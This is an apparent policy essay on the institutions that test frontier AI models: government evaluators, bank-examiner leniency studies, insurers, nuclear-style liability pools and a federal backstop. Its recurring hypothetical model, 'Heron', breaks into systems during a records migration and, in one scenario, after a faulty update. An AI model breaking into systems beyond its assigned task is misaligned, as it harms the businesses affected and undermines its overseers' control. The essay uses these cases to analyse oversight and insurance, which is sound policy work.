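Britain's AI Security Institute has the money and staff that CAISI lacks, but in September it nearly lost access to new American models because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them until US agencies had examined them. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies."

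If a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs American power stations, it makes sense to fix the flaws before more people get the model. But British power stations may use the same software, and the institute's job is to warn their owners. Delaying the institute's access also deprives the developer of a second opinion when it would be easiest to act on.

Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the White House had dropped its request. The episode, which lasted less than three weeks, showed that an evaluator with no right to access can depend on a foreign government's goodwill as well as the developer's. The EU's AI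 Office would not need Washington's consent to examine a model on sale in Europe, though a developer could delay selling it there.

### Governments as customers and promoters

Governments also buy AI. Gizmodo reports that earlier in 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose." The two sides were in court over this when the Commerce Department ordered the June suspension. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, accepts that the suspension may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. But retaliation is hard to rule out because the two disputes overlapped and the government kept its evidence secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Joe Allen, 2026) gives this history as a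 reason for Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

A government that relies on a model may also be too lenient. Suppose the tax agency has used Heron for a year to move old records to a new system. If a public evaluator then discovered Heron's break-ins, the agency would have to stop work, check what Heron had touched and explain itself to Congress. Its managers would have good reason to ask for a second look before anyone published the finding. Companies have a similar interest. According to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), technology firms were suggesting safety measures to the White House in August partly to keep their federal contracts.

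Governments also want their own AI industries to win. CAISI's mandate includes protecting American companies from foreign regulation, and Budd asked it to publish more to maintain the country's competitive edge. The same conflict is milder in Europe, where the AI Office is supposed to both promote and police AI.

Policy can change with an election. The Biden administration set up the American center as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. Trump also rescinded Biden's AI rules, and by June, Axios' *AI+ Government* was describing his alternative as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Change has been less drastic in Britain. Its institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025 and dropped some subjects, such as bias, but it has kept growing under two prime ministers since Sunak.

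### Money and staff

CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each in salary, benefits and office space, with nothing left for computing. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The money would help, but it would be awkward for the center to depend on the largest company it examines to lobby for its budget. Some people hope that the center's new informal ties to the White House will bring it more funding, ABC News reports, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

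Low pay creates a second risk, that evaluators will go easy on companies they hope to join. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi looked for this among US bank regulators by tracing careers through thousands of published résumés. They found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if leniency earned them jobs. This fits the idea that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when enforcement is strict. If so, an ambitious evaluator has a reason to be tough and well informed. The economists also found that regulators, especially the better educated ones, were staying for shorter periods. Losing skilled people may therefore be a bigger problem for AI evaluators than favors to future employers.

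### One bank, two examiners

Banking offers much better evidence on whether public examiners are lenient. Many American banks have state charters, and both a state and a federal regulator supervise them. To avoid duplication, the two regulators often alternate examinations, 12 or 18 months apart. Each examination ends with a confidential rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), and both regulators use the same scale and rules.

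Sumit Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used these rotations in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), which covers 1996 to 2010. The rotation sends state and federal examiners to the same bank on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's health. Comparing their ratings across different banks would prove little, because weak banks might get one kind of examiner more often. Suppose a bank gets a 2 from the state, a 3 from the federal examiner and then a 2 from the state. At one bank that could be a coincidence, but if ratings at thousands of banks rise and fall with the rotation, the examiners must be the cause.

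The four economists found such a pattern. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly undid this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital relative to their risks under federal examiners than under state ones. Where state regulators were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay the government aid they got during the financial crisis.

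Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the reasons. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, which would suffer if a bank had to cut its lending. Smaller budgets and less skilled staff explained part of the gap. They found no sign that state examiners were trying to get jobs at banks. The study can't prove that the federal examiners were right, since an examiner can be too strict, but the failures suggest that the states were often too generous.

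The study shows how much public examiners can differ even when they apply identical rules and neither works for profit. A national AI evaluator has roughly the same relationship with its country's developers as a state regulator has with local banks. It will hear about the jobs and investment that might be lost if its verdict is strict, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people in other countries. This is a reason for British and American evaluators to test the same models, as they did with Kimi K3. It also made the September request unwise, even though the request concerned only who went first.

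### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989 to supervise savings banks, or thrifts, which specialize in home loans. The agency relied on fees from the banks it supervised, and a bank could switch to another regulator by changing its charter. Public agencies could therefore compete for customers, much like the private evaluators that critics fear will lower their standards to win business.

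In 2007 Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, moved its bank from another federal regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS got 12% to 15% of its revenue from its biggest customer, Washington Mutual. Senate investigators found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual in five years, yet the agency did little to make the bank correct its lending. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 with about $307 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

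The OTS also allowed IndyMac, another large mortgage lender, to count $18 million received in May 2008 as capital held at the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top regulatory category for capital, but the bank failed two months later. Because AIG owned a small thrift, the OTS was also its supervisor when it was rescued that September.

The examiners at Washington Mutual were evidently competent, since they found the problems, but their superiors failed to act. Government evaluation of AI could fail in the same way, so someone has to check both whether the testers are good and whether their findings lead to action.

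The OTS example is weaker evidence than the rotation study, because thrifts held mostly mortgages and many would have failed in a housing crash under any regulator. Large banks with other supervisors also needed rescuing. But a 2014 paper by Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, supports the same conclusion. It found that regulators gave better ratings to banks that had just switched to them than to similar banks they already supervised.

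Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and generally barred banks from changing regulators to escape a serious enforcement order. It let other bank regulators keep charging fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but a reactor owner cannot switch to another regulator. Fees seem most dangerous when the companies paying them can switch. None of the main public AI evaluators charges developers, but an evaluator that fears developers will stop inviting it may be nearly as eager to please them as the OTS was to please banks.

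### Legal protections

Governments protect other public examiners from pressure in several ways. A statute can fix an agency's duties, courts can review its decisions, and audit offices can inspect its work. A duty to publish lets everyone else judge the results. The AI evaluators have few of these protections:

| Evaluator | Legal basis | Outside review | Duty to publish test results |
|---|---|---|---|
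| AI Security Institute (UK) | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | National Audit Office and Parliament | None |
| CAISSI (US) | Part of the Commerce Department | Government Accountability Office, an inspector general and Congress | None |
| Cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 (US) | An order that any president can revoke | Inspectors general and Congress; courts in disputes over records | None; the tests are classified |
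| AI Office (EU) | The AI Act | EU courts and the European Court of Auditors | No general duty |

The EU's AI Office has the most secure position. A new Commission could not abolish the office's powers without changing the law, and the Commission must report by August 2028 on how well the office works. But the office is part of the Commission, whose political leaders can decide which cases to pursue. The FRONTIER Act would give American evaluation a basis in statute but put it under an official whom a president could normally dismiss.

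Court review mostly protects developers. A company that the AI Office fined unfairly could ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce the fine, and an American developer can challenge an order it thinks is retaliation. This protection is valuable because the power to suspend a model is easy to abuse. But when an evaluator passes a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to sue, and members of the public usually can't sue until the model has harmed them. Court review likewise would not have made the OTS stricter with Washington Mutual.

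Audit offices could catch some of that leniency. An auditor with access to the files could have listed the 500 deficiencies and asked what happened to each. Auditors are less likely to notice that a test was badly designed, because few have the technical knowledge. Publication helps more with design flaws, since it lets specialists outside government repeat a test or point out its problems. None of the four evaluators has a duty to publish, and CAISI's experience in June shows what can happen when publication depends on permission.

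### Checking secret work

The government has to keep test questions and answers secret, but it has much less reason to hide how long a review takes, what a developer can do if it disagrees, or which law gives the government its authority. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the framework was supposed to include rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Officials could probably publish most of it and black out the rest.

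The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. That would help address the Center for American Progress's worry that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. People with security clearances, such as staff at the research centers the federation has proposed using, need to check the classified tests. The federation considers it an advantage that these centers already work with the agencies whose tests they would check.

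It is also a conflict of interest, because the Defense Department sponsors several of these centers and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A center that found fault with the NSA's tests would be criticizing part of its main customer, much as a certifier criticizes its customer when it fails a developer. Congress could reduce the conflict by having the Government Accountability Office choose the center and receive its report.

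Bank ratings show that outsiders can check secret decisions without exposing them. The ratings that Agarwal and colleagues studied are confidential, and a bank may not reveal its own. Lucca, one of the economists, worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the group analyzed thousands of ratings and published the overall pattern without naming any bank. They found that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones.

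AI evaluators could let cleared researchers do the same, but they test far fewer models than bank regulators examine banks. Suppose two agencies each tested the same ten models in a year and disagreed about two of them. Even if the agencies were equally strict, there would be a 50% chance that the same one was more lenient both times. With six disagreements, the chance that the same agency was more lenient every time would fall to about 3%. Collecting that many disagreements could take several years of joint testing, and the researchers would need both agencies' results for every model, including those that neither government wanted to publish.

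## Who has reason to test for harms too large to insure?

A government can tell its evaluators to look for catastrophes whether or not anyone would profit from finding one. A private evaluator usually needs a financial reason to look, and an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. If the limit is $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a model does $1 billion of damage or $200 billion.

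### What a safeguard is worth

A developer's interest in preventing harm is also limited, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model could cause $200 billion of damage, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of that from 0.3% to 0.2%. The safeguard's yearly value to each party is one-thousandth of what that party would lose in the disaster.

| Who | Loss in the disaster | Yearly value of the safeguard |
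|---|---|---|
| Society | $200 billion | $200 million |
| A developer with $20 billion to lose | $20 billion | $20 million |
| An insurer with a $1 billion policy limit | $1 billion | $1 million |
| A certifier whose business is worth $50 million | $50 million | $50,000 |

These values also limit what each would spend on testing. Suppose a round of tests has a 50% chance of revealing the danger and persuading the developer to install the safeguard. Ignoring the safeguard's own cost and any benefit after the first year, the tests are worth up to $100 million to society, $10 million to the developer, $500,000 to the insurer and $25,000 to the certifier. If the tests cost $2 million, the developer would gain by paying for them, but the insurer would lose money. If they cost $30 million, only society, of those in the table, would gain by paying, and it would get back more than three times the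 cost.

This disaster would cost the developer its $20 billion with or without insurance, because the damage is far more than the developer and its insurer could pay together. Insurance therefore does not make the developer more careless about it. But the two together have only $21 billion at stake, about a tenth of the damage. The law could make developers buy catastrophic cover, as Trout proposes, but someone would have to supply the money to pay claims. Trout and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers, and they consider much larger losses all but uninsurable.

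The richest developers have more to lose than the one in the example. Anthropic was heading for a valuation of $900 billion in May 2026, so its shareholders could in theory bear a $200 billion judgment in full. Some harms would exceed even that valuation. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion of health-related losses in the United States alone, and a model that helped someone start a pandemic could do similar damage. Victims would also have to win in court, which could mean tracing the damage to the model and proving negligence.

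Developers also use contracts to limit what their customers can claim. Allen notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year could recover no more than that if the model did $50 million of damage to its records. A hospital that had never been a customer would not have agreed to the cap and could sue for the full amount.

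Tests for small harms sometimes protect against large ones. An insurer that reads Heron's logs to prevent $100,000 break-ins may also prevent a break-in at a power station, because the same behavior causes both. The insurer has much less reason to test whether a model gives good advice on growing a virus, since that danger may cause no insured losses until it causes an enormous one. Trout and colleagues apply similar reasoning to human extinction, which nobody can insure against. They think that covering lesser disasters with the same causes may help control the risk.

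### When losses strike together

Insurers also worry about correlated losses, which strike many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million because of an AI system. Its expected claims are $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the customers use Heron and one bad update would harm them all, the insurer might pay nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs to have $10 billion available.

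Real customers are probably closer to the second case than insurers would like, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, explain why this shared dependence is harder to insure against than a hurricane. A hurricane starts outside the insured businesses, and insurers can roughly estimate the damage from its wind speed, but they have no similar measure for a faulty model update.

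In principle, an insurer that could lose $10 billion across its policies because of Heron has a much stronger reason to examine it than an insurer with only one policy at stake. But its customers can't give it access to the developer's logs, and excluding the loss from coverage costs less than investigating it.

### Exclusions and the developers' own cover

AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley want to limit AI claims. W. R. Berkley's wording, which Allen quotes, bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen points out that a plaintiff could strip a company of its cover just by mentioning AI in a lawsuit. AIG has said it wanted the option of using its exclusion but has no current plans to do so.

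Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, has published three exclusions for generative AI, available since January 2026, so insurers don't have to write their own. Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have asked to adopt AI exclusions, mostly with Verisk's wording. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also working on exclusions for AI agents.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. One of Berkley's exclusions applied to 39 of the 55 threats. Several insurers advertised cover for made-up answers or declining accuracy, but they found none that offered to cover the failure of one model across many businesses. Since they relied on public information, largely marketing material, insurers may cover even less than they found.

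Many older policies don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies as of March 2026. An insurer that has never counted this exposure doesn't know it has a reason to examine anyone's model. Once it has, it may just add an exclusion instead of examining models.

The developers have little insurance for companies of their size. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had $300 million of cover. Allen gives no comparable figure for Anthropic, which agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers. These reports are about a year old, and either company may have bought more cover since.

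With combined coverage of $300 million, OpenAI's insurers would together value the safeguard in the example at $300,000 a year. Specialist AI policies for other businesses have limits of $25 million to $50 million, so an insurer that sold one would value the safeguard at $50,000 a year at most, no more than the certifier does.

Allen explains the shortage with nine conditions that insurers have used since 1982 to judge whether they can cover a risk. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found in 2025 that generative AI failed three outright, including the requirements that the largest possible loss be limited and that insurers have enough information about the customer. Allen considers the lack of information the most basic problem. Better examination could fix that, but it would not make a $200 billion loss small enough for private insurers to cover.

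### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the best precedent for insurers who want to help control catastrophic risks. Private insurers would not cover American reactors on their own, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act makes reactor owners responsible for all nuclear damage to the public, and they must give up most legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. It also sets a limit on what they can owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) give the current amounts:

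| Source of money | Who pays | Most available for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for each plant site | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| A surcharge of up to 5% on those payments | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Further compensation | Congress decides | No set amount |

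If an accident did $10 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would pay the rest, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of a well-run reactor could therefore owe $100 million because of a mistake at someone else's plant, payable at no more than $24.7 million a year.

The pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sends inspectors to the plants, and so does Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers damage to the plants themselves. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose peer-review teams visit and score each plant. The mutual considers these scores when it sets premiums, so a plant with a low score can pay more.

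However, a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also inspected the plants, wrote the safety rules, licensed the reactors and could shut them down, so the insurers' effect is hard to isolate. Researchers can't easily compare plants with different insurers, because one pool provides liability cover for all the plants and one mutual provides their cleanup cover. Comparing the years before and after Three Mile Island doesn't help much either, because peer review, the requirement to insure cleanup costs and tougher federal regulation all followed the accident.

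The insurers probably couldn't have replaced the regulator. In 2025 the pool's average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million, which had to pay for claims as well as inspections.

Even this system leaves most of the largest losses uncovered. In a $200 billion nuclear accident, the insurers and reactor owners would pay at most $16.3 billion to compensate the public. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points would save them $16.3 million a year in expected payments, about a twelfth of the safeguard's value to society. Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service compares it with the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

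Supporters answer that victims might otherwise wait years for compensation or never get it. At Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American nuclear accident has used up the first layer of insurance, so nobody knows how well the other layers would work.

An AI version would spread the cost over far fewer companies. Five developers would each have to pledge $3 billion to match the $15 billion pledged for 95 reactors. Allen adds that a nuclear accident happens at one known place, while a faulty model could harm thousands of businesses at once, with no single regulator to count the damage.

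### A federal backstop

Allen still wants Congress to prepare a backstop, a promise that the government will cover losses too large for private insurers. It would follow the order of the nuclear system, in which the company's own insurance pays first, the industry pays next and public money comes last. He mentions roughly $500 million for the first layer and the low tens of billions for the second, but considers the order more important than the amounts. Congress would wait for better data on AI losses before settling the details. Fathom, which sponsored Allen's research, promotes licensed certifiers, and he recommends them too. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement, with compulsory insurance for developers and federal cover for the rarest disasters.

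The law would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance, set a threshold for losses and name the official who decides whether an event qualifies. Otherwise, lawyers might argue for years over whether an event qualified. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of claims. They settled in January 2024.

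The main objection to a backstop is that it gives insurers less reason to examine anyone. In the example, an insurer bearing $20 billion of the loss would value the safeguard at $20 million a year, but at only $1 million if the government covered everything above $1 billion. Leung and colleagues compare six ways to handle the failure of a widely used model and rate moral hazard highest for a government backstop. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance has created moral hazard. Allen argues that a backstop that never paid out would cost nothing, but the promise of one could still make insurers and developers less careful.

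Allen replies that federal money should cover only the losses beyond what private money covers, so that developers and insurers still lose a lot in any disaster. The objection also assumes that an insurer would otherwise cover $20 billion, when it would more likely exclude the risk. After the September 11 attacks, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism, and the lack of cover halted construction projects and grounded aircraft until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues argue that people already expect the government to help after a disaster, which weakens their reason to prevent one. If the government formally promised that help, it could ask for safety measures, disclosure or payment in return.

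These replies make a good case that a backstop need not reduce scrutiny, but it would add scrutiny only if the government charged for the risk. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory program in which the government covers developers directly and charges each according to its risk. Suppose private money paid the first $16 billion of the $200 billion loss and the government paid the remaining $184 billion. If the developer installed the safeguard, a fair fee would fall by $184 million a year. That saving would restore most of the developer's reason to install it.

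The government would have to measure how much the safeguard helped, so a public evaluator would be doing an underwriter's work. But officials might try to please the industry by setting the fees too low. Under the terrorism program, the government recovers some of its costs through surcharges on commercial insurance, so careful companies help pay for careless ones. Trout also concedes that the financial argument fails for existential risks, because a government could not pay for those either.

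Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's coauthors, wants courts to make developers pay for near misses. Suppose a model does only $1 million of damage, but the incident had a 1% chance of becoming the $200 billion disaster. A court could add $2 billion in punitive damages, which a developer with $20 billion could afford. If such near misses had a 10% chance of happening each year, the expected penalty would be $200 million a year, the same as the expected harm to society. A developer would have good reason to look for near misses, but also to hide the ones it found. The court would also have to estimate the chance that the incident would have become the disaster, and experts could easily disagree about whether it was 1% or 0.01%.

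### Estimating disasters that have not happened

Allen wants loss data before Congress designs a backstop, but past claims can't show what an unprecedented disaster would cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit propose in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) that the government make insurers estimate that cost. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who studies regulation.

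The model is a yearly exercise the Treasury runs as part of the terrorism insurance program. Officials describe an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate how much they and the government would each have to pay. All but the smallest insurers in the program have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia and use malware to shut down a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the exact location of the crash and assumes the provider restores service within a week. Insurers' estimates for one past scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion.

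A similar exercise for AI might use a scenario in which an update makes Heron, running at 5,000 customers, break into other companies' systems over one weekend. Each insurer would have to find out which of its customers use Heron and add up the policies that might pay. This could reveal a correlated loss before it happened. Officials might also notice cheap precautions, such as testing each update on a few customers first. The estimates might be rough, but the exercise would be cheap, since the whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

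Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be more varied and much larger than most terrorist attacks, but answer that insurers already estimate the damage from cyberattacks and epidemics, whatever causes them, and that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001. They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears. This last argument is less convincing, because an estimate of what a disaster would cost doesn't show how likely it is.

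The proposal would require insurers to estimate losses, but not to offer cover or test a model. The terrorism program requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers. Without that duty, an insurer that discovered a $10 billion exposure to Heron might exclude Heron from its policies at the next renewal. The following year it could truthfully tell the Treasury that it would lose almost nothing, although the danger to everyone else had not changed. The government could avoid this by asking insurers to estimate the total damage, including damage that no policy covers.

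Someone would still have to estimate how likely each disaster is, and public evaluators could help. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have measured how often models hack their way through a simulated company network. The Treasury could base a scenario on those results and ask insurers what it would cost if criminals used one of those models against 10,000 real companies.
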